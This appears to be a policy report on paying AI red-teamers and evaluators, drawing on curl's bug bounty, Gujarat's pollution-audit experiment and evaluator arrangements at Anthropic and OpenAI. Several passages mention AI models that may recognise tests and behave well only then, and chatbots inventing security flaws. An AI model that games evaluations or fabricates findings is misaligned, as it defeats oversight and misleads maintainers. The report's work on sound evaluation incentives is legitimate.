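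To use coverage pay, a funder must be able to list the areas worth searching, but the most dangerous weakness may be one that nobody thought to list. Funders should therefore leave red-teamers some hours, paid at the same rate, to search wherever they like. A small bounty open to outsiders can serve the same purpose.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented recent case of pay for finds comes from ordinary software. curl is a free tool for moving data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. By January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, an average of more than $1,100 each. In those years more than 15% of reports described real security flaws, and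 Stenberg considered the scheme a success.

In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. Many of the reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", in which a chatbot had invented a flaw and described it convincingly. In September 2025 the curl project was getting three or four reports a week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*), and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. A single report could occupy several of them for hours or days. Stenberg also thought that even the people who weren't submitting slop had become less interested in helping and more interested in arguing that minor problems were critical.

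The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reports fell sharply. GitHub was badly suited to confidential reports, so the project went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying.

Reports then came in at about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them were confirmed, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost all the reports involved AI. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

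It's unclear whether ending payment is what stopped the rubbish reports, because three things changed within a few weeks. The project stopped paying, it switched platforms twice, and AI tools got much better at finding real flaws. The timing does fit, and Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the explanation.

There is evidence that money wasn't the only cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. So paying doesn't by itself bring a flood of reports. By late April 2026, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Ruby, had told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. This suggests that better tools would have improved curl's reports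 even if the bounty had continued.

There is also some evidence the other way. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality. In the same month, curl's unpaid reports improved. The comparison is rough, because Bugcrowd's clients are very different from curl. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April because of poor reports.

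I think the safest conclusion is that curl didn't need to pay for vulnerability reports by 2026. Ending the rewards didn't stop people from reporting real flaws, as it might have if payment had destroyed their willingness to help for free. In the autumn, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described the bounty as a product of a time when finding flaws took a lot of human labour and money persuaded people to do it. AI tools now do much of that labour.

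This may not apply to a bounty like OpenAI's. Someone who finds a flaw in curl can point to a public report, but OpenAI's red-teamers give up the right to discuss what they find, so OpenAI has to rely more on money to attract them. Unlike curl, OpenAI also controls who may take part.

### More good reports can be harder to handle

The rise in the share of curl's reports that were confirmed doesn't show how much the team's work grew. The figures below assume 3.5 reports a week in 2025, seven a week in spring 2026, and six team hours per report.

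| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Share confirmed | 5% | 15.5% |
| Confirmed flaws per week | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Other reports per week | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Hours of checking per week | 21 | 42 |
| Hours of checking per confirmed flaw | 120 | 39 |

Each confirmed flaw cost much less, but the team had twice as much checking to do. The workload probably grew by more than that, since Stenberg says better reports take longer to assess. In *The pressure* he says he is working longer hours than ever, and that his wife has raised concerns about it for the first time.

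By late October, the project had been receiving about ten reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October (2026). At six hours each, checking them would take 60 hours a day, or more than seven people working full time. The project responded by asking people to post all but the most serious reports publicly from 26 October, so that outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

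An unusually clear test of AI-generated reports came in November, when Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed security flaws in one email as part of its free scanning of important open-source projects. The maintainers judged that five were security flaws, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The remaining one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the weakness it warned about.

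Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only 11% identified the kind the scan claimed to have found. Many included code to reproduce the problem, which shows that something happens but not that it matters. Stenberg writes that producing a working demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's job and now takes "a prompt or two". A demonstration still helps in checking a report, but it is no longer much of a sign that the reporter knows what they're doing.

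### How other bounties have changed their prices

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, ran into similar trouble. Software companies use this fund to reward people who find flaws in widely used open-source software. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reported in April that the fund had stopped taking submissions because the people receiving reports couldn't keep up. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* notes that the fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% to support repairs. HackerOne said that this balance needed to change.

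Whether pay should shift towards repairs depends on where the bottleneck is. At curl, assessing a report takes hours or days but fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, so paying for assessment would help more. Outside red-teamers can't retrain an AI model, but they can work out whether 20 successful attacks share one underlying weakness, and a funder could pay for that analysis by the hour.

Google instead changed its prices. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, it raised its maximum reward for the most serious kind of attack on its Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, and it is focusing its Android rewards on flaws that AI tools find harder to spot. The basic reward for a common class of flaw in the Chrome browser fell to $500, with more for flaws easier to exploit, and security researchers pointed out that some rewards were a tenth of what they had been.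 Google also asked for short Chrome reports containing proof of the flaw, since its own tools can now write the explanation. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

Google closed part of a different programme. From 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid. That seems to contradict Stenberg, who wrote in the same month that AI-assisted reports were typically accurate. Google and Stenberg may partly differ on what counts as valid. Most of curl's reports aren't security flaws either, and a programme that rewards only security flaws would have to reject them. People may also send weaker reports to programmes that pay.

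GitHub (2026) kept its bounty open to everyone but split it in two, with much higher rewards for people it invites.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Researchers earn an invitation to GitHub's better-paid programme by finding one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low ones. This split uses the sorting effect well, because it keeps the public programme as a way in and reserves the best pay for people who have shown their skill. The weak point is the option to qualify with seven low-severity flaws. Together they earn only $1,750 in the public programme, but the seventh also quadruples the researcher's pay for later finds of low or high severity. At curl, low-severity flaws are the ones AI scans produce most easily. GitHub would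 get a better signal of skill by counting only flaws of medium severity or above.

None of these changes was an experiment, and the programmes changed several things at once, but they are the closest evidence available about what happens to a bounty when searching takes much less effort. A funder of AI red-teaming should expect the same effects, since most of the methods in Feffer and colleagues' review were automated.

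### Deciding what counts as a find

Paying for finds requires a definition of a find that two people would apply in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to judge samples of the crowd's attacks, and agreement was poor. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers and the original attackers scored 0.32. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised the score to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' own ratings raised it to at most 0.55. If a third of attacks succeed, a score of 0.55 means that two reviewers disagree about one attack in five. That may be acceptable for research, but it would lead to frequent arguments about payment.

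OpenAI avoids most of this by fixing the test questions in advance. The funder only has to decide whether the model answered the questions it was supposed to refuse, not whether an answer was harmful in general. However, the bounty gives no information about harms outside the list, which is a reason to cover those with hourly or coverage pay.

Telling red-teamers exactly what counts could also affect what they find. In Feffer and colleagues' experiments, which used AI models as attackers, fewer attacks succeeded when the instructions defined the harm, and more succeeded when they gave examples. The experiments used only five basic templates, which differed in other ways, and people may respond differently from models. A funder still has to define what a bounty covers so that people know what they will be paid for, but it could add a few examples of accepted and rejected finds from an earlier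 round, with any dangerous details removed.

The payer, rather than the reporter, should also decide how severe a find is. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem. curl's maintainers compare each new report with how they judged recent ones, which keeps them consistent and gives reporters earlier decisions to appeal to.

A company that judges its own bounty saves money whenever it rejects a claim. One remedy is to set aside the whole prize budget at the start and promise to spend all of it on red-teaming, for instance by adding unclaimed money to the next round. Rejecting a valid $50,000 claim then saves the company nothing. Large disputed claims should go to an outside judge who is paid by the hour.

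### Duplicates

Duplicate reports become more common when many people run the same tools, as Stenberg has found. Paying only for the first report is simple and limits the cost, but it encourages people to submit before checking their work, because anyone who takes time to check may lose the payment to someone who found the same flaw and didn't.

A better rule for flaws that aren't urgent is to collect reports for two weeks and split the reward among everyone who reported the flaw in that time, so that nobody gains by rushing. The funder has to know who the participants are, though, because one person with five accounts could collect five shares. Programmes that accept people by application, as OpenAI's does, can check identities more easily. For urgent flaws, the first good report should get the full amount, because delay puts users at risk.

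The funder should count attacks as one find if a single repair would stop them all. That is often unclear until the developer has tried a repair, so the funder could pay for one find immediately and pay for later attacks if they still work after the repair. A red-teamer who spent a week on the second version of an attack shouldn't have to wait months to learn whether it counts as a separate find, so a 30-day deadline for that decision seems fair.

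Reports of flaws the company already knew about cause the most resentment, because the red-teamer can't verify that the company knew. A company can record each known flaw in a dated file and give an outside judge access to it.

### Checking capacity

A funder should work out how many reports it can check before it announces a reward. If two people can each spend 20 hours a week on checking, and a report takes four hours, they can handle ten a week. Once 20 reports are queued, a new one has to wait two weeks for an answer, so the programme should stop accepting reports until the queue shrinks. The rules should include this limit from the start. When Google paused its programme, it at least kept the old terms for reports it had already received.

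Limiting how many reports each person can submit does more than asking for quality. Someone with an AI tool can produce a false report in minutes. If it has a 1% chance of being accepted for $1,000, it is worth $10 on average to the sender, so a hundred are worth $1,000. Reviewing them at four hours each would take the funder 400 hours. GitHub allows newcomers without a good enough record on HackerOne up to four submissions at first, which would cut the value of this tactic to $40 per account. Honest newcomers lose little, because few have more than four good finds at the start.

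Charging a fee for each report would also discourage bad ones, and people have often suggested it to Stenberg. He decided against it when he ended curl's bounty. International payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and some people with real findings would stay away. Limiting submissions gives most of the same benefit without the work of handling payments.

Reports should also be short. The curl project asks people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. A funder can pay only for reports that include a summary of no more than 150 words and a way to reproduce the result.

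A funder's budget should also cover the work of checking reports, which may cost more than the rewards. At curl's 2025 rate of one real flaw per 20 reports, six hours of checking per report meant 120 hours for each real flaw. Even at $50 an hour, that is $6,000 of checking for a reward that had averaged a little over $1,150.

### Changing the price

The right reward for a flaw depends on how long it takes to find. If a certain kind of flaw takes 40 hours to find on average, a $2,000 reward pays $50 an hour. If a new AI tool cuts the search to two hours, the same reward pays $1,000 an hour, and the funder should expect many more reports. A reward of $100 would restore the old rate. Google's changes follow this logic, lowering rewards for many browser flaws and raising them for attacks that remain difficult.

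Funders can estimate the time by asking successful red-teamers how long they spent, including on failed attempts. The answers will be rough, and some people may exaggerate to keep prices up. A sudden rise in reports of one kind is a more reliable sign that the price is too high. An unclaimed reward is a weaker sign that the price is too low, unless the funder knows from logs that capable people tried.

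Cuts to bounty rates should apply only to future reports. GitHub did this in 2026, when it judged anything submitted before 27 July under the old rates. But this doesn't protect someone who is 80 hours into a 100-hour bounty when the rate falls. People who have already registered an attempt should keep the old rate for a fixed period, say 60 days.

Long notice also has a drawback, because people will hurry to submit every doubtful report they have before rewards fall. A funder whose checkers are already overloaded would do better to close the programme for a few weeks, clear the queue and reopen at the new rate. Increases can start at once and should cover attempts already under way. OpenAI raised its reward for GPT-5.5 while testing on that model was still open, so people who had started when the reward was $25,000 could win $50,000.

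## Paying evaluators without buying the verdict

A funder can check a red-teamer's attack by rerunning it, but nobody can check an evaluator's judgement that way. Evaluators who want more work also know which verdict an AI company hopes for. So who pays the evaluator and who picks them matter as much as the size of the fee. The best evidence on this comes from factories in western India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

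Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm that the factory chooses and pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories.

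The old system had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), so some auditors can't have been taking all the readings.

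The research team made three changes for the selected factories in the first year. It assigned each factory an auditor at random. It paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. It also sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. The auditors knew these back-checks could happen but not when.

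In the second year the team added a bonus for accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

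| Audits compared with back-checks | Factory chooses and pays | Random auditor, paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings that audits put within the legal limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Extra share that audits put just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 27 points | 9 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

Under the old system, auditors tended to report narrow passes. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, and 59% of the back-checks were over it. A narrow pass presumably attracted less attention than a spotless result. The new system reduced this but didn't end it, as 39% of its soot readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

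The gain came from firms changing how they reported, not from more honest firms sorting into the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more pollution at the factories where the pool paid it. This is the study's most useful result for anyone hiring evaluators, because it shows that a firm that would shade a report for one payer can write a more honest one for another.

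About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the selected factories than at the others, almost entirely because of cleaner wastewater. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

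Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest evaluation of an AI model will change a company's behaviour only if somebody is ready to act on it, and most AI evaluations are not backed by a regulator with comparable powers.

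### What the experiment can't separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the pool, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. If the fee rose without back-checks, the auditor could keep the extra money or return it to the factory as a discount.

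The bonus came a year later, which gives some indication of its effect. Reported pollution at the selected factories had been falling gradually, probably because the factories were cleaning up. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. Duflo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the bonus improved accuracy, but note that the evidence is nonexperimental.

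Feedback may also explain the jump. To show auditors how the bonus worked, the team first applied the formula to each auditor's readings from the first year. Auditors therefore learned how accurate they had been at about the same time as they learned that they would be paid for accuracy. Some may have improved because they now knew that someone was measuring their accuracy. A funder could give that feedback without a bonus.

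The flat fee, random assignment and back-checks worked without the bonus. Reported pollution at the selected factories was already well above the comparison group's in the first audit season. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, since auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check became more accurate at factories under the old system, where they had not expected one.

The results carry over only partly to AI evaluation. Soot can be measured with an instrument and then measured again, but an AI evaluation mainly produces a judgement. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. An audit visit took about a day, but an evaluator may need months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such settings. They also warn that two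 years may be too short for collusion between auditors and back-checkers to appear.

Even so, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat is the usual one. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. They estimated the new system's gross cost at about $1,300 per factory and its gross benefits at $7,300, but described these numbers as far from definitive.

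### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit ratings are more like AI evaluations than soot readings are, because a rating is an expert's opinion of how likely a rare bad event is, in this case a borrower failing to repay its debts. Most large rating agencies charge the issuer, the company whose bonds they rate, but a few charge investors instead.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. In one, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. That pattern is hard to explain by differences in method alone, because those would not obviously grow with the money involved, though the study was not an experiment.

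Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled debt. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An evaluation organisation can apply this by keeping the people who negotiate contracts with AI companies away from the people who write the verdicts.

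Issuers could also shop around by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and hiring the one they liked best, while the others earned little or nothing. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront. An AI company could likewise ask three evaluators for an informal opinion and commission a report from the most lenient. Paying all three for the preliminary work and publishing the names of everyone the company consulted would make this much less attractive.

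### Fees that depend on the finding

Accounting and the law have long treated pay for a particular finding as disqualifying. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules, an auditor loses independence by doing any work for an audit client for a contingent fee, meaning one that depends on the result. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers note that most jurisdictions consider it improper to pay an expert witness a contingent fee. Lawyers themselves may often take a share of the winnings, because everyone knows they are arguing for one side, while an expert is supposed to tell the court what is true.

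An AI evaluator is in the expert's position, and OpenAI already states that its payments to outside assessors don't depend on what they find. Every evaluation contract should include this rule, because it costs nothing and forbids the crudest way of buying a verdict.

The rule against tying the fee to the finding doesn't cover the prospect of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator charges an AI company a flat $200,000, of which $50,000 is profit. If the company would rehire it on the same terms 80% of the time after a reassuring report and 40% of the time after a critical one, the reassuring report is worth an extra $20,000 in expected profit (40% of $50,000). The contract wouldn't mention this, and both sides could truthfully say that the fee didn't depend on the finding.

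Limiting how long one evaluator can work for one company helps only a little. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but an auditor known for leniency could still find work at other factories. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company removes the $20,000. If a lottery picks the next evaluator from a list of four, each has a one in four chance regardless of what it wrote last time.

A bonus for finding danger is no better. A foundation that worries about AI might offer an evaluator $20,000 for each serious danger the evaluator uncovers, believing this only balances the company's influence. The bonus would give the evaluator a reason to describe an ambiguous result as alarming, and readers a reason to dismiss even justified warnings.

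### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

Several quite different arrangements now exist in AI, sometimes within one company.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. But AI companies give it free tokens (the units of text by which they charge for their models), which are a kind of payment that a company could withdraw.

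Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026. Six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

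The loss of the veto matters even when the veto would not have been used. Five days after the announcement, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it had agreed to under the older terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, none to the conclusions. But a veto can influence a report without anyone using it, because the writers know from the first draft that it exists.

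Anthropic itself pays a different evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, to place evaluators inside the company, though it conceded that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture could survive losing one client, which a small nonprofit might not. But the team doing the work may depend on the contract much more than the firm does, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

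OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, it listed the US and UK safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of o3 (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI reported their findings in its own published documents "where possible and relevant", so it decided how much of them to include.

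OpenAI's newer terms give the assessors more control. In November 2026, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review whether they are keeping their commitments.

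| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can delay or change publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | METR's donors | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic could veto or redact |
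| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which allows it less freedom to publish than METR |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | OpenAI generally offers payment; METR takes no company money | OpenAI, with each assessor's agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Auditors promised to the White House | Presumably each company | Each company | Undisclosed; none of the dated commitments covers publication |

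The third column barely changes from row to row. Donors pay for METR's work, but an AI company still decides whether METR gets access. In Gujarat, the reformed audit system took both the choice of auditor and control of the fee away from the factory.

### Company money or pooled money

The first argument for letting companies pay is how much money they have. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR told donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Donations have kept METR independent of company money, but on these numbers they are unlikely to pay for thorough evaluations of every leading company.

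Fairness is another reason to pay evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger and older industries. Evaluators who work for free subsidise companies that could easily afford to pay them.

Companies also control access, which evaluators increasingly need. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Companies use their models internally long before releasing them, and many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Evaluators therefore have to work inside the company while it is still developing the model.

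The argument from access shows that companies must cooperate, but not that they must pay. METR's staff have access like an employee's and take no money for it. The argument from scale is stronger, but it only shows that the money has to come from companies, and they can provide it without choosing the evaluators. If six companies each paid $10 million a year into a common fund that set the fees and chose the evaluators, the fund could support a dozen lines of work of the size METR described.

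Nobody has tested a fund like this in AI. The Gujarat experiment isn't quite a test of it either, because the money in the pool was raised for the study and didn't come from the factories. Companies that pay into a fund might threaten to leave after a harsh report. A multi-year commitment would weaken that threat, and a legal duty to contribute would remove most of it.

Donor funding can also create conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, issued by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. To illustrate its gaps, he imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then runs an evaluation organisation on money from their father, who invested in the company.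 Midway through the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

Donors can also be biased in the opposite direction. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can cite those ties to dismiss it, even if they didn't affect the verdict. Reports would be harder to dismiss if the money came from a fund with several kinds of contributor, including companies, governments and foundations that disagree about AI.

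Some influence involves no payment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered conflicted. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has given METR.

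Gyges is right that METR isn't independent in the way the law requires of an accountant, but he goes too far in treating it as no check. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026 and published that finding, and Anthropic still expanded METR's access in October. One published criticism is a small sample, though, and it doesn't show what would happen if a report threatened a profitable release.

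A common fund would do least to fix evaluators' fear of losing future access. A company could let the fund's evaluator in and then answer its questions slowly, or give it an older model. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this form of influence. Agreeing on an access list before anyone knows which evaluator will use it would help. So would evaluating several companies at once, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because one company's withdrawal doesn't end a joint exercise and is visible to everyone. The pilot still depended on the companies' goodwill, since they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

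### Paying for accuracy on a re-test

The Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor earned it by matching the back-check, whether the factory was clean or dirty. Funders of AI evaluations can do the same for the parts that a second team can repeat, such as test scores.

Suppose an evaluator runs 800 tests of whether a model can complete steps of a cyberattack, and the model truly succeeds in 55% of them. The company would prefer 30%. The evaluator's bonus could be set in three ways.

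| Bonus | What an honest report of 55% earns | What a false report of 30% earns |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 if the rate is below 40% | Nothing | $10,000 |
| $10,000 if the rate is above 60% | Nothing, though a false report of 65% would earn $10,000 | Nothing |
| $10,000 minus $500 for each point of difference from a re-test | About $9,000, if the re-test differs by two points | Nothing |

Only the last of these makes honesty the best-paid option. It also avoids the steps in Gujarat's scheme, where an auditor who fell just outside the most accurate half lost 12,500 rupees per audit. But the $9,000 bonus is less than the $20,000 that the evaluator in the earlier example could expect from pleasing a client, so someone who cared only about money would give up the bonus and write the reassuring report. If a lottery chose the next evaluator, pleasing the client would no longer earn that $20,000,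 and the $9,000 bonus would be enough. Funders should therefore first change who chooses the evaluator, and add an accuracy bonus later, if at all.

The re-test has to be large enough that the bonus doesn't mostly reward luck. If a model passes half of a very large set of tests and two honest teams each run a random 50 of them, their results will differ by at least ten percentage points more than a third of the time. At $500 a point, a gap that large costs an honest evaluator at least $5,000. With 800 tests each, it would almost never happen by chance.

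Repeating a fifth of the tests in every evaluation is better than repeating every fifth evaluation in full, because it costs about the same and no evaluator can hope to avoid being checked. The second team should not see the first team's results, and the fund should pay it a flat fee, since a bonus for finding errors would give it a reason to invent some.

An evaluator's result can match a re-test and still be wrong. The back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants, in the same places, with the same equipment as the auditors. If an AI model behaves well because it recognises a test, two teams running that test will get the same misleading number, and both will look accurate. The fund should sometimes ask the second team to design its own tests of the same ability. It shouldn't base the bonus on those tests, because honest teams using different tests will often get different results.

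Evaluators should get no bonus of any kind for the verdict. Splitting the job between people, as Holmström and Milgrom suggested, keeps an accuracy bonus on the test scores from drawing effort away from the verdict. A second reader is the nearest thing to a back-check on the verdict. The fund can give the same evidence to another evaluator, pay them for two or three days, and publish both opinions if they differ.

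### Terms that protect the report

A funder who can't set up a common fund can still offer evaluators better terms than most have had. The fee should be due when the report is finished, whatever its conclusion. A company that insists on choosing its own evaluator can sign a three- or four-year contract that it can't cancel. The evaluator is then tempted to please the company to win renewal only near the end of the contract, instead of every year.

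The contract should list what the company may remove, such as details that would help someone build a weapon, and set a deadline for requesting removals, perhaps 30 days. After that the evaluator publishes. METR already opens its reports with a short statement on redactions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing further that mattered to its conclusions had been redacted. Readers can learn a lot from whether a report includes such a statement, especially when it doesn't.

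Free tokens need similar terms. The company can commit a fixed amount at the start, or the funder can buy the tokens at the normal price, so that a draft that criticizes the company doesn't put the rest of the work at risk.

Job offers are harder to deal with, because a fee can't compete with a salary four times as large. Bak-Coleman faults AEF-1's check on employment for missing pending offers. A contract can require evaluators to report any job approach from the company within a day and to stop working on its evaluation until they have turned down the job. A ban on joining the company for a year after the evaluation would be stronger, but evaluation organisations already struggle to compete with AI companies for staff, and some good people would refuse to sign. The funder should raise the fixed fee to compensate evaluators for accepting the ban.

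## Three worked pay plans and how to test them

The three plans in this table are illustrations. Their hourly rates are within the range experts have accepted elsewhere, but a funder should replace them with its own figures.

| | 40 forecasters, one year | Ten red-teamers, four weeks | One evaluation of a new model, eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | $200 per monthly survey, plus $1,000 at the end | $60 an hour for 80 hours | $144,000 for a team of three |
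| Outcome part | Up to $1,000 more or less at the end, for beating or trailing an AI model | $750 per serious weakness, for up to four | Up to $10,000 for test scores that match a re-test |
| Trigger for payment | A complete survey with acceptable written reasons | An acceptable write-up of each search; a weakness the judge can reproduce | Delivery of every agreed part of the report |
| Who judges | Two reviewers for the reasons, a named person for the outcomes | An outside judge | The funder's officer for completeness, a second team for the scores |
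| When the money arrives | Monthly, then 28 February | Weekly; within 14 days for a weakness | A third at the start, at the midpoint and on delivery; bonus a month later |
| Largest possible payout | $176,000 | $78,000 | $154,000 |

### Forty forecasters for a year

Each monthly survey has six questions and takes about four hours. Five of the questions, or 60 over the year, will have an answer by 31 January. The sixth is about the long run and asks for written reasons. A panelist's accuracy on the 60 questions raises or lowers the final payment:

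February payment = $1,000 + $20,000 × (AI model's average Brier score − panelist's average Brier score)

The payment can't fall below zero or rise above $2,000. Someone who knew they had reached either limit could gamble or stop trying without losing any pay, so the funder keeps the scores and the model's forecasts secret until February.

| Panelist | Monthly fees | February | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
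| Strong: right to differ from the model by ten points every time | $2,400 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| Average: differs by ten points, with the truth halfway between | $2,400 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Copies the model but writes acceptable reasons | $2,400 | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| Careless: twenty points away from a model that is right, with two sets of reasons rejected | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

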